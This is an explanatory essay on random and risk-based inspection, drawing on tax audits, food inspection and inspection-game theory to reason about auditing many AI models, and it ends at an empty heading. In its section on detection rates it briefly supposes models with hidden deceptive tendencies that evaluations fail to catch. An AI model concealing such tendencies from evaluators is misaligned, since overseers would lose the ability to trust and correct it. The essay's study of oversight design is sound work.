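# Random and risk-based inspection as a model for auditing many AI systems

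## How inspecting a sample can police a whole population

Inspection by sampling lets an authority enforce a rule on more subjects than it can examine. Inspectors examine some of the subjects, penalise the violations they find, and rely on the chance of inspection to deter violations among the rest. Tax authorities, food inspectors, drug regulators and the bodies that oversee financial auditors all work this way. The population is all the subjects to which the rule applies, such as tax returns, factories or AI models. The inspection rate is the share of the population that inspectors examine in a given period, and the detection rate is the chance that an inspection finds a violation when there is one. What sampling can achieve depends largely on these two rates and the size of the penalty.

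AI is a candidate for the method because qualified evaluators are scarce. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, estimated that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability of their time. METR, one of the best-known non-profit evaluators, had between 21 and 50 staff at the time, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had just over 100 technical staff. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, assumed that some audits would need up to a dozen people to gather evidence on a single threat. At that rate, 300 evaluators could pursue 25 threats at once. Public repositories list more than a million models, many of them derivatives made by altering other models. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported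 that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the companies they examine. A strict rule on independence would shrink the pool further.

This shortage is an argument for having fewer models, because a concentrated industry would be easier to supervise. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes and found that public bodies do more of the auditing themselves where the risks are high and a few firms dominate the market. Radio devices, by contrast, are too numerous and varied for the American regulator to test each one, so private bodies do most of that work. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union would need hundreds of public staff to audit AI, and they expect a surge of new developers and models to increase that number. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in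 AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously but objects that centralising access for safety's sake lets a handful of private companies decide who can work at the frontier.

Audit work grows in proportion to the number of models for some purposes, but hardly grows at all for others. The argument for fewer models depends on proportional growth.

### Four ways of choosing whom to inspect

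Random selection means choosing subjects by lot, with known probabilities. Inspectors draw from a list called a sampling frame, so they can never select a subject that is missing from it. Compiling this list is difficult for AI. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Outsider Oversight* that organisations rarely disclose which algorithms they use, so outsiders struggle to identify targets.

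Risk-based selection means choosing subjects because evidence suggests they are more likely to break the rule or would do more harm if they did. AI evaluators already do this informally. According to Brundage and colleagues, they cannot examine everything, so they prioritise by a system's expected risk and by how much they would learn from examining it. Events can also count as evidence. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) list triggers such as a jump in capability, a change to monitoring or a serious incident, though they note that many of these would be visible only inside the company, so the inspector would depend on the company to report them.

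Under a fixed cycle, an authority inspects every subject in turn. This is thorough and suits small populations, but an authority with 10,000 subjects and capacity for 200 inspections a year would need 50 years to inspect them all. Subjects also know in advance when their inspection is due, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the date can curate documents and coach staff.

Inspectors can also wait for complaints. Raji and colleagues found that American public inspections, where capacity is short, tend to start from a complaint or a rough judgement of risk. In one study they cite, complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes performed at later inspections. But people complain unevenly. Residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems with their streets, and someone whom an algorithm rejected for a job may not know that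 an algorithm was involved.

None of these methods lets the subject choose whether to be inspected. This matters because most outside evaluation of AI has been voluntary, and Charnock and colleagues observe that developers may be more willing to commission a review when they expect a good result. Favourable reviews obtained this way are poor evidence about the developers who did not ask for one.

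### What a random sample can find

Suppose a share p of the population breaks the rule, and inspectors draw subjects by lot. One inspection misses every violator with probability 1 − p. If the population is large, n inspections all miss with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one violator is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5 per cent of subjects are violators, inspecting 59 at random gives just over a 95 per cent chance of including at least one violator, but it takes 299 inspections if only 1 per cent are.

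The size of the population does not appear in the formula. Fifty-nine inspections work as well for ten thousand subjects as for a million, provided that the inspectors draw at random from a complete list. A small population requires somewhat fewer, because each inspection removes a noticeable share of the remaining subjects. With five violators among 100 subjects, 45 inspections are enough. Having many more AI models to audit therefore adds little work if the purpose is to learn whether a problem of a given frequency exists.

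The calculation so far assumes that an inspection never misses a violation. If the detection rate is d, each random inspection finds a violation with probability p × d, which replaces p in the formula. At a detection rate of 60 per cent, the 59 inspections become 99 and the 299 become 498. For AI, the detection rate may be the least well-known number in the calculation. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluations often miss failures, and that the worst behaviour an evaluator sees is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do. Nobody has a well-measured detection rate for, say, hidden deceptive tendencies in a model, and without one a clean record is hard to interpret.

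Where detection is good, a clean record puts an upper limit on the plausible violation rate. If n random inspections find no violations, the limit at 95 per cent confidence is the rate p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. This is very nearly 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 clean inspections, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 per cent of subjects are violators; after 300, fewer than about 1 per cent, which in a population of 10,000 still allows up to 100 violators. If an inspection detects a violation only with probability d, the limit rises to 3/(n × d), so at 60 per cent detection, 100 clean inspections rule out only rates above 5 per cent.

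The same arithmetic applies within a single audit. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models modelled on aircraft certification, would have the regulator repeat a representative sample of the safety experiments a developer reports, and suggests not telling the developer which ones. If a developer had falsified one experiment in twenty, repeating 59 chosen at random would have at least a 95 per cent chance of exposing a falsified result, assuming that falsified results cannot be reproduced.

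However, a sample large enough to find one violator can still miss most of the others. If 500 of 10,000 subjects are violators, 59 random inspections will catch about three. The other 497 or so will keep breaking the rules unless the prospect of inspection deters them.

### When the chance of inspection deters

Inspection can improve compliance both among subjects that have been inspected (specific deterrence) and among those that have not been but know they could be (general deterrence). A sampling regime depends mainly on general deterrence, since inspectors visit only a minority of subjects in any one year.

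The standard account goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 treated breaking the law as a gamble that people take when it pays on average. A subject that weighs only money will comply if

inspection rate × detection rate × penalty > gain from violating

Take the authority with 10,000 subjects and 200 inspections a year. Its inspection rate is 2 per cent. If its inspectors catch half the violations they could catch, a violator runs a 1 per cent risk, and the penalty must exceed 100 times the gain. (The penalty here is everything that a caught violator loses. If the authority takes back the gain itself, the fine on top must exceed 99 times the gain.)

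Deterrence depends on the size of the population. If the 10,000 subjects become 100,000 and the inspectorate stays the same size, the inspection rate drops to 0.2 per cent and the penalty needed to deter violations rises to 1,000 times the gain. A shortage of auditors relative to the number of models therefore weakens deterrence but has little effect on measurement.

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the idea to income tax in 1972, treating violation as a matter of degree. Their taxpayer chooses how much income to declare, pays tax at a rate t on that amount and, if audited, pays a penalty at a higher rate π on the rest. Hiding the first pound saves t for certain and costs π if there is an audit, so some evasion pays whenever the audit probability times π is less than t. With a 30 per cent tax and a 2 per cent chance of audit, π would have to reach 1,500 per cent of the hidden income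 to prevent evasion. Disliking risk does not change this threshold, because the first hidden pound puts so little at stake, but it does limit how much more the taxpayer hides. The corresponding case in AI would be a developer that reduces its safety testing without abandoning it.

Penalties this large run into legal and financial limits. If the law caps the penalty at ten times the gain, the inspection rate times the detection rate must exceed 10 per cent. At 50 per cent detection, that means visiting more than one subject in five each year, compared with one in fifty in the example. Bankruptcy also sets a cap, because a firm cannot lose more than it owns. If a firm is worth 20 times what it saves by leaving out a safeguard, a fine of 100 times the saving deters it no more than a fine of 20 times. The problem is worst where a firm with few assets can do a great deal of harm, which could well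 be true of a small group that releases a dangerous derivative.

Subjects also act on their own estimate of the odds, which may be wrong. If detection stays at 50 per cent, a subject that believes the 2 per cent inspection rate is 10 per cent will comply once the penalty exceeds 20 times the gain, while one that believes it is half a per cent will not comply until the penalty exceeds 400 times the gain. Publicity about inspections can therefore provide some of the deterrence that inspections do. A visit can also lower a subject's estimate. A firm that has just been inspected may conclude that the next visit is years away, or that inspectors miss a lot, and so become less likely to comply, the opposite of specific deterrence.

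Some regulated parties obey the rules because they think they should. Others care more about their reputation than about fines, and an authority that publishes its findings adds the loss of customers to the penalty without needing a court to impose it.

Deterrence depends on the product of the inspection rate and the detection rate, so on a fixed budget, an audit that costs ten times as much must detect violations ten times as often to deter equally well. Suppose, for illustration, that the same money buys either 20 deep audits with 90 per cent detection or 200 light ones with 30 per cent. A violator among 10,000 subjects faces a 0.18 per cent risk of being caught in the first case and 0.6 per cent in the second. This fits a judgement by Brundage and colleagues, who think that auditors could probably provide broad coverage of frontier developers at low levels of assurance but could not at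 present meet universal demand at the highest. However, detection rates differ by type of violation. A light test that only puts questions to a model from outside may be unable to detect a failure in the company's internal controls, in which case running more of these tests would not deter that violation.

### Why the inspector has to be unpredictable

So far the inspection rate has been a given. An inspector, though, also responds to what subjects do, and game theorists study the two sides together as the inspection game. Let violating gain the subject 1 and let the penalty be 20, with detection at 50 per cent. An inspection costs the inspector 1, and catching a violation is worth 40. Leaving out the harm of the violation itself, which the inspector suffers in either row, the payoffs are:

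| | Subject complies | Subject violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | inspector −1, subject 0 | inspector 19, subject −9 |
| Inspector stays away | inspector 0, subject 0 | inspector 0, subject 1 |

No combination of fixed choices is stable. If the subject is sure to comply, the inspector saves money by not visiting. If the inspector is sure not to visit, the subject violates, which makes a visit worthwhile, but if a visit is certain, the subject complies again. In the only equilibrium, which is mixed, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options. The subject is indifferent when the chance of a visit is 10 per cent, because the expected penalty (10 per cent × 50 per cent × 20) then equals the gain of 1. The inspector is indifferent when the chance of a violation is 5 per cent, because the expected benefit of a visit (5 per cent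 × 50 per cent × 40) then equals its cost. The visits must not follow a visible pattern, or the subject could see when violating is safe and the equilibrium would break down.

Counterintuitively, doubling the penalty to 40 leaves the violation rate at 5 per cent, because the inspector responds by inspecting half as often. The inspector can avoid this by committing in advance to visit slightly more than 10 per cent of subjects whatever happens. Every subject that weighs only money will then comply, but the inspector must keep paying for inspections that find nothing and resist temptation or budget cuts that would end them.

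*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) examines when unpredictable inspections are worth their drawbacks. It models a firm whose quality shifts between high and low, and is more likely to be high if the firm makes an effort. The public learns the quality only from inspections, and the firm's earnings depend on its reputation. If the regulator only wants to keep the firm making an effort, the cheapest policy is random timing with a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of a visit next month is the same however long ago the last one was. Announced dates encourage window dressing, where the firm works hard before the visit and slackens after it. Raji and colleagues cite evidence consistent with this from a study of 205 English hospitals, which patients found cleaner during inspection periods.

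If the regulator mainly wants information, fixed dates work better, because an inspector would learn little just after the last inspection and much more a year later. Varas and colleagues give restaurant hygiene as a typical case for random visits, and American aircraft, which have scheduled checks every 400 to 600 flight hours, as a case for fixed ones. When both aims matter, the best policy in their model gives each firm a "holiday" from inspections after each one. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects a fraction of the firms immediately and moves the rest into a pool, from which it draws firms for inspection at a constant rate.

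When a project may end in success or breakdown before the inspector arrives, the best timing for inspections also depends on the kind of work. If the work is mainly maintenance, neglect makes an early breakdown more likely, so a negligent manager gives little weight to a distant inspection date that the project may not reach. Random timing is then the cheapest deterrent, because there is always some chance of a visit soon. If the work is mainly innovation, idleness delays the breakthrough and keeps the project going, so an idle manager is still there on the fixed date and periodic inspection is cheapest. Imperfect inspections weaken the case for randomness somewhat, because a second inspection soon after the first tends to miss the same things. Keeping a deployed AI model's safeguards in working order looks more like maintenance than innovation.

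Two further results favour predictability. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) studies a subject that can report its own lapses to an authority. It finds that compliance is highest when the authority inspects in regular cycles and suspends them while the subject admits to non-compliance. This result assumes that the authority cannot commit itself to a schedule; if it could, random visits would again be better. Edward Lazear's 2006 paper, as summarised by Varas and colleagues, concluded that monitoring should be predictable when it is very expensive. The inspectorate with 200 visits and 10,000 subjects shows why. If compliance requires an inspection rate of 10 per cent, spreading the visits evenly produces a rate of 2 per cent and deters nobody. If the inspectorate instead announces that it will randomly inspect only within one group of just under 2,000 subjects, it secures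 compliance in that group but not among the rest.

Surprise inspections also have practical limits at AI companies. Charnock and colleagues point out that a visit to a developer's offices may require vetting, managed devices, supervision and sometimes a pause in a large training run, all of which are hard to arrange without notice. They add that surprise has little benefit when whatever is being inspected is difficult to doctor beforehand.

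### Random draws against targeted ones

If 500 of the 10,000 subjects are violators, 200 random inspections will find about 10 of them, assuming perfect detection. If the authority instead uses a risk score, built from past results or complaints, to pick subjects that are four times as likely as randomly chosen ones to be violators, the same 200 inspections will find about 40. Random selection therefore catches fewer violators per inspection, and an authority that used nothing else would catch only a quarter as many as it could with the risk score.

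But the 40 violations found through risk-based inspection are a very poor guide to the whole population. They represent 20 per cent of the subjects inspected that way, and applying that rate to everyone would give an estimate of 2,000 violators when there are 500. The 10 violations found through random inspection, a rate of 5 per cent, give the right estimate, though sampling error puts the range at roughly 2.5 to 9 per cent. Only random inspection measures how common violations are and whether they are becoming rarer. It is also the only fair test of the risk score, because an authority that inspects only high scorers never discovers the violations it misses among low scorers, and updating the score from those same inspections doesn't correct the problem.

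Many regimes therefore use both random and targeted inspections, as the American tax authority does with its audits. The tidiest way to combine them is stratified sampling, which divides the population into groups and samples each at its own rate. Suppose the 1,000 subjects with the highest risk scores include 200 violators and the other 9,000 include 300. If the authority inspects 150 of the high scorers and 50 of the rest, it can expect to find 30 violators in the first group and one or two in the second. That is about eight fewer than if it had inspected 200 high scorers. But because it knows the rate at which it sampled each group, it can scale up its findings to estimate the total number of violators, though with only 50 inspections the estimate for the larger group is very imprecise.

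The larger group also contains most of the violators, 300 of the 500, even though each member is unlikely to be one. Under pure targeting, a subject that knows its score is low faces no risk of inspection. With 50 random visits among 9,000 subjects, the risk is about half a per cent, so deterrence would require a penalty of 180 times the gain from a violation, even with perfect detection.

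## Tax audits in the United States and Denmark

The American Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has run random and targeted audits side by side for decades, and researchers have used its records to estimate how much auditors miss and how taxpayers respond. According to the IRS's *Data Book, 2025* (2026), Americans filed about 161 million individual income tax returns for 2021, and the agency has audited 0.3 per cent of them. At that rate, the deterrence condition requires a penalty more than 300 times the gain, even if auditors miss nothing. The usual American penalties are 20 per cent of the unpaid tax for negligence and 75 per cent for fraud. Yet taxpayers voluntarily pay, on time, about 85 per cent of what they owe. The threat of an audit is far too weak to explain this level of compliance if people weigh only money.

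### From tax return to audit

Most checking involves no auditor. The IRS's *Compliance presence* describes how employers, banks and other third parties tell the agency what they paid each person, and computers compare those reports with tax returns. In the fiscal year to September 2025, the IRS received 4.5 billion reports. It contacted taxpayers whose returns did not match them, closing 987,460 such cases and assessing a further $5.9 billion. It also used the reports to prepare returns for people who had filed none, which led to 592,773 cases and $2.9 billion. Together, the two programmes handled about three times as many cases as audits did.

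Matching cannot verify income that nobody else reports, such as a plumber's cash takings. For such income, the IRS uses a statistical formula, the discriminant function, to score how likely an audit of each return is to change the tax due, based on past audits of similar returns. Experienced staff then read high-scoring returns, drop those with an innocent explanation and mark the items that an auditor should examine. The IRS selects some returns for other reasons, for instance because a business partner is already under audit. It mostly skips the staff review for claims for the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-paid workers, and uses automated rules to choose which ones to question.

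The IRS can audit a taxpayer by post, asking for proof of a single item, or in person, examining bank records and receipts and sometimes extending the audit to other years. In fiscal 2025 it closed 497,621 audits, 81 per cent of them by post. The 19 per cent done in person accounted for $19.1 billion of the $26.8 billion in extra tax that auditors recommended. A taxpayer who disagrees can appeal within the agency and then go to court.

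The chance of an audit depends heavily on income. For 2021, the latest year for which the normal time limit on audits has passed, the IRS audited 0.2 per cent of people with incomes between $25,000 and $500,000, 0.9 per cent of those between $1 million and $5 million, and 6.6 per cent of those with $10 million or more. The rate also rises towards the bottom of the income range, reaching 0.7 per cent among people who claimed the earned income tax credit. The IRS audited 36 per cent of corporations with assets of at least $20 billion.

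These rates will probably fall. The number of IRS revenue agents, who handle the more complex audits, fell from 10,736 in September 2024 to 8,609 a year later. According to an August 2026 report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, summarised in The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026), the agency lost about 27 per cent of its examination and collection staff over fiscal 2025 and started about 30 per cent fewer audits of individuals. Its division for small businesses and the self-employed paused new audits from March to September 2025. The Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections* adds that the inspector general's count of IRS staff fell by another 11 per cent by 10 January 2026.

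Audit revenue fell by 35 per cent, after rising by 41 per cent the year before. NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026) links the rise to earlier hiring. Revenue in a single year is a rough guide because audits can take years to bring in money. Reuters' *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* quotes Treasury officials as saying that enforcement revenue rose by 12 per cent in the first five months of fiscal 2026. Most enforcement revenue, however, comes from collecting unpaid balances.

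### The random audits behind the tax gap

The Internal Revenue Service measures how common non-compliance is through a separate scheme, the National Research Program, which began with returns for 2001. Audits chosen on suspicion cannot measure this, so the program audits a random sample of individual returns, stratified by features such as reported income, self-employment and credits claimed. Auditors can question any part of these returns, whereas an ordinary audit often looks at a few items.

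The IRS uses the results to recalibrate the scores that guide ordinary audits. The results are also the main source for estimating the tax gap, the difference between what taxpayers owe and what they pay on time. *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the IRS estimate as $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016. Individuals who under-reported their income tax accounted for $278 billion of that.

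The estimate came out six years after the last tax year it covered. The IRS has also published a projection of $688 billion for 2021, but it assumes that people complied at the same rates as in 2014 to 2016, so it cannot show whether years of falling audit rates made taxpayers less honest.

The random sample has shrunk as well. It contained about 45,000 returns for 2001, between 12,500 and 14,200 a year from 2006 to 2015, and about 4,000 for 2021, or roughly one return in 40,000. A sample of 4,000 returns can still support a national estimate, but estimates for subgroups are less precise. The programme used to include more than 2,500 claimants of the earned income tax credit each year and now includes fewer than 500. If nothing else changes, a sample one-fifth as large has a margin of error more than twice as wide.

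The IRS has redesigned the sample to get more from fewer audits. Machine-learning models first predict each return's risk of non-compliance and the likely change in tax. The agency then draws 1,500 returns at random, with every return having some chance of selection, from groups chosen partly for how much they could help the models detect new kinds of non-compliance. From the remainder, it picks another 2,500 whose filers are likely to owe a lot. GAO found that the IRS had dropped the old method after the 2019 tax year, before it could fully compare the two, and had left much of the technical documentation in draft.

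### How much the auditors miss

Even these audits miss some under-reporting. The random audits for 2014 to 2016 indicated $145 billion a year in under-reported individual income tax. The published estimate of $278 billion includes a correction for what auditors missed, so nearly half of it is non-compliance that nobody observed.

The correction, called detection controlled estimation, uses differences between examiners. Suppose three examiners each audit a batch of returns and find, on average, $1,000, $600 and $200 of unreported income per return. If the batches are alike, the gaps reflect the examiners' skill. The statistician takes the best examiner as the benchmark and raises the overall average from $600 to $1,000. The IRS does this separately for different types of income and controls for other differences between the returns. It generally needs each examiner to have audited at least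 15 returns with the same kind of item.

Taken at face value, the correction implies that auditors find about 52 cents of every dollar that the best examiner would have found. For sole proprietors, people who run an unincorporated business alone, the correction raises the estimate from $34 billion to $80 billion, which implies that auditors find about 43 cents. These auditors have legal powers and long experience, and they examine returns more thoroughly than usual. A similar estimate for AI evaluation would require many evaluators to examine similar systems against a common standard.

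IRS officials told GAO that they do not know whether the correction is too high or too low. It is too low if even the best examiner misses a certain kind of evasion, because it then adds nothing for that kind. This could well happen with rich taxpayers. In a pilot, IRS specialists in wealthy taxpayers and the agency's usual examiners independently reviewed returns with incomes above $30 million, and the two groups generally identified different issues. Evasion through offshore accounts and partnerships is also hard for any auditor to detect. The correction may be too high if an examiner reports violations that did not occur, because it may count those mistakes as better detection and scale up other examiners' results to match.

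The correction is also hard to test. Officials said the IRS cannot audit the same taxpayer twice, so it cannot send a second examiner to check the same return. Smaller samples add to the problem because fewer examiners will handle 15 similar returns. GAO also found that officials in the division whose examiners carry out the audits were unfamiliar with the method, so nobody was using it to find out what examiners overlook and train them to catch it.

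### What an audit does to later tax returns

*A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) measures specific deterrence using random audits of returns for 2006 to 2014. Ordinary audits go to people who were already more likely to cheat, so comparing them with other taxpayers would be misleading. The researchers matched each randomly audited taxpayer with the one closest in income, from the same sampling group and year, who had not been selected. Before the audits, the two groups paid similar amounts of tax. Afterwards, the audited group paid about $300 more a year, and the difference persisted for the 14 years that the researchers could observe.

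The average random audit brought in $1,026 directly. The later payments, discounted at 3 per cent a year, were worth another $3,258, or 3.2 times as much.

Boning and colleagues combined this multiplier with the cost and revenue of ordinary face-to-face audits to calculate how much an extra dollar spent on auditing would bring in. For taxpayers between the 90th and 99th percentiles of income, it brings in about $3 at first and 3.2 times that amount in later tax, for a total of a little over $12. For the bottom half of earners, the total is about $5. Audits of richer people take longer, but the extra tax they find more than covers the cost.

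The multiplier is much less certain for the top 1 per cent, where the data are consistent with both a large negative effect and later revenue worth five times the initial yield. An earlier study of the same programme, by Jason DeBacker and colleagues, found that audits made the top fifth of earners pay less in later years. Boning and colleagues traced this finding to a faulty comparison. People with unusually high incomes in one year tend to earn less in the following years, and the earlier study mixed groups whose incomes had been falling for different lengths of time.

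Applying the multiplier to ordinary audits also involves an assumption, because people chosen at random may react differently from people chosen on suspicion. The researchers compared ordinary audited taxpayers with similar unaudited ones and got a multiplier of about 2.5, which gives the assumption some support. It is less clear why people pay more after an audit. Some may fear another audit, while others have learned that a deduction is not allowed. The revenue is the same either way, but only the small share of taxpayers whom the IRS audits learn about their mistakes this way.

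Other studies have found that an audit, or the threat of one, can lead some taxpayers to report less income. Sebastian Beer, Matthias Kasper and colleagues (2020), in *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Noncompliance?*, followed self-employed Americans after ordinary audits. Those who had to pay more tax reported more income the next year, but those whom the auditors had cleared reported less. Some may have concluded that auditors are easy to deceive. In Minnesota, Joel Slemrod, Marsha Blumenthal and Charles Christian (2001) studied letters that warned randomly chosen taxpayers of a close examination of their next returns. People on low and middle incomes reported more than an unwarned control group, while people on high incomes reported less. The researchers suggested that wealthy taxpayers, who often have professional advisers, may treat an audit as a negotiation and start with a low figure.

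### Taxpayers whom nobody audited

General deterrence is harder to measure because everyone faces some chance of an audit, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. *The Comprehensive General Indirect Effect of Auditing Individual Income Tax Returns* (Plumley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the IRS and the research organisation MITRE, estimates this deterrence from the uneven fall in audit rates after 2008. The rate fell by about half for most kinds of return and by almost 80 per cent for one group of high earners, but rose for some small traders.

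The researchers measured how misreporting in the random audits for 2006 to 2015 varied with the audit rate that similar taxpayers had faced three years earlier. The delay allows time for audits to start and for news of them to spread through accountants, colleagues and relatives. It also means that misreporting cannot have caused the change in audit rates, because the IRS had already made those decisions. The table gives the estimated effect on a return that contains the relevant type of item.

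| Item on the return | Change in misreporting if the audit rate rises by one percentage point |
|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | −$36 |
| Pensions, interest and dividends | no clear effect |
| Partnership income and capital gains | −$447 |
| Self-employment income, rents and farm income | −$392 |
| Deductions and exemptions | +$95 |
| Tax credits | +$95 |

Audits deter cheating most where income is hard to verify and auditors check it often. The last two rows show that when audit rates rose, people reported more of their income but, perversely, also overstated deductions and credits more. Plumley and colleagues think some taxpayers shifted their cheating from one part of the return to another, a pattern they say IRS officials have seen in other enforcement work. The shift largely disappeared in the second half of the period.

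Converted into tax, the estimates imply that each dollar spent on audits brought in about $3 from the people audited and between $5 and $20 from everyone else. The $5 figure covers the whole period, and the $20 figure uses the estimates for 2011 to 2015, when audit rates were falling steeply. Assuming a delay of two years instead of three reduces the return from everyone else to about $3.

The upper end of the range should be treated with caution because the analysis relies on changes in audit rates over time and so can't control separately for each year. Anything else that made taxpayers less honest over the same years could look like an effect of fewer audits, and the IRS was also cutting back other kinds of enforcement in the later period. Earlier studies put the indirect revenue at between two and 11 times the direct revenue, but two of those that Plumley and colleagues review found mixed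 evidence of any effect. The existence of general deterrence is fairly well supported, but its size is uncertain by a factor of at least four.

The staffing cuts of 2025 will be another test. If the three-year delay is right, the response should begin to appear in returns filed in 2026 and 2027. Random audits of those returns will take years to complete and will be far fewer than in the period that Plumley and colleagues studied.

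### Denmark's audits and letters

A Danish experiment tests deterrence more cleanly and helps explain why so many people comply when audits are rare. For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Henrik Kleven, Martin Knudsen and colleagues worked with the Danish tax authority on a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters to randomly chosen employees from both halves. It told some that it would certainly audit them, and others that it would audit half of the people who received the letter. A control group received no letter.

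The first round of audits found that Danes failed to report about 0.3 per cent of the income that employers, banks and other third parties had reported to the tax authority. They failed to report roughly two-fifths of the income that no third party had reported. Because third parties reported about 95 per cent of all income, the overall evasion rate was only about 2 per cent.

Both the audits and the letters then led people to report more self-reported income, and the letter announcing that an audit was certain had a larger effect than the one announcing a 50% chance. Neither the audits nor the letters affected income reported by third parties, which was already almost fully declared. Because people were assigned to each treatment at random, these differences are good evidence that the treatments caused the changes. But the letters went only to employees, who have little self-reported income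 to hide, so the letter experiment does not show how the self-employed would have responded.

Danes therefore complied where they could not easily cheat, and were not especially honest. Whether someone had income that nobody else reported explained much more of the evasion than age, sex and other personal characteristics did. The American pattern is similar. According to GAO, taxpayers misreport about 1 per cent of income that is subject to substantial third-party reporting and about 55 per cent of income with little or none. Random audits for 2014 and 2015 found that about 65 per cent of people with income from a sole proprietorship had understated it, by an average of $13,500. This income accounts for $80 billion of the tax gap, while wages account for $7 billion, even though total wages are far larger.

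Independent reporting may well improve compliance more than auditing does. An audit raises the chance of detection for a few people, whereas employers' reports make it nearly certain that the authority will detect misreported wages on anyone's return, at little cost to the authority. Employers also have reasons to report accurately, because wages are tax-deductible and a false report would need each employee's cooperation. In AI, the closest equivalent would be a record kept by someone other than the developer, such as a cloud provider's log of the computing power used in a training run.

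However, the comparison between types of income is not an experiment, and outside reports improve honesty only about what they cover. In *Dodging the Taxman* (2017), Paul Carrillo, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal studied firms in Ecuador whose declared revenue was lower than third-party records implied. When the tax authority notified them of the discrepancy, many firms that amended their returns raised their revenue to match. They also raised their declared costs, which nobody reported independently, by 96 cents for each extra dollar of revenue, so they owed hardly any more tax. Auditors can therefore concentrate on the items that third parties don't report, but they still have to audit those items.

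### Who bears the cost of targeting

Hadi Elzayn, Evelyn Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The agency does not record race or use it to select returns. The researchers estimated race from names and neighbourhoods, which is why they give a range.

Much of the disparity arose among people claiming the earned income tax credit, so it did not come simply from Black taxpayers being more likely to claim it. To find the cause, the researchers used random audits, which show what an audit would find on returns the usual rules seldom select. They then simulated different ways of choosing claimants. Selecting the returns with the most under-reported tax would not have led to a higher audit rate for Black claimants, but pursuing other goals that may sound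 equally neutral would have.

One IRS aim was to avoid audits that find nothing. This favours returns that are very likely to contain some error, however small, over returns that are less likely to contain one but could hide much more tax. Another aim was to look for wrongly claimed credits instead of all under-reported tax, which shifts audits towards checking whether a child qualifies and away from unreported business income. Limiting the number of complicated returns had a similar effect, because returns with business income take more work to audit. The claimants who file those returns are disproportionately not Black. The disparity therefore came largely from what the IRS was trying to find and what it could check with little work, and removing race from the data could not have prevented it.

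In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's early research supported the finding. That September he announced changes to the selection rules and a substantial cut in postal audits of the earned income tax credit and similar credits. According to IRS figures, the audit rate for people claiming the credit fell from 1.0 per cent for 2020 to 0.7 per cent for 2021, and was 0.8 per cent for 2022, though the 2022 count is not final. The figures do not show how much of the fall was due to the new policy. They also do not show whether the racial gap has narrowed, because the IRS does not publish audit rates by race.

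Without random audits, the IRS could not have compared its choices with the alternatives. But each random audit takes time that an examiner could have spent on a more suspicious return. Peter Henderson, Ben Chugg and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce this lost time in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* by using the same audits for both purposes.

If the IRS divides its budget between targeted and random audits, it estimates the tax gap from the random ones alone. Henderson and colleagues instead sort returns into bins by the unpaid tax a model predicts. They give bins with higher predictions a greater chance of selection and draw returns at random within each bin. Every return has a known, nonzero chance of selection, so every audit can count towards the estimate.

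The authority weights each finding by one divided by the return's chance of selection. If an auditor finds $500 of unpaid tax on a return that had a one in ten chance, the finding adds $5,000 to the estimated total. The same $500 on a return with a one in 1,000 chance adds $500,000. Over many draws the estimates are correct on average, but one unexpected finding on a low-risk return can greatly change a single year's estimate. This problem gets worse as the authority concentrates its audits on high-risk returns, so it has to keep the lowest chances of selection from falling too far.

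Henderson and colleagues tested the method in simulations on past random audits whose results were already known. It found about as much unpaid tax as methods that pursued only revenue, and it still produced an unbiased estimate for the whole population. However, that estimate covers only what auditors can detect, and the weights do not correct for evasion they miss.

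## Food safety inspections

Even inspecting everything leaves violations undetected if inspectors cannot see them. Congress requires the US Agriculture Department's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) to inspect every animal before slaughter and every carcass afterwards, according to FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2019). Inspectors are present whenever a plant slaughters animals, and they can slow or stop the line. But a chicken line can run at 140 birds a minute, so a carcass passes about every 0.4 seconds. In February 2026, FSIS proposed raising the limit to 175 birds a minute, ProFood World reported.

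Inspectors look for visible disease and dirt. However slowly the line moves, they cannot see bacteria such as Salmonella, which cause much of the illness people catch from meat. In May 2026, FSIS dropped the rule that inspectors must routinely cut into pigs' lymph nodes and feel their organs, partly because this may spread bacteria between carcasses (The National Provisioner, 2026).

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees nearly 80 per cent of the American food supply, including most seafood, dairy products, fruit and vegetables. In July 2024 it had 432 investigators for about 75,000 food plants and warehouses in the United States and another 125,000 abroad. It visits most of the domestic sites once every few years.

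### How the FDA schedules its visits

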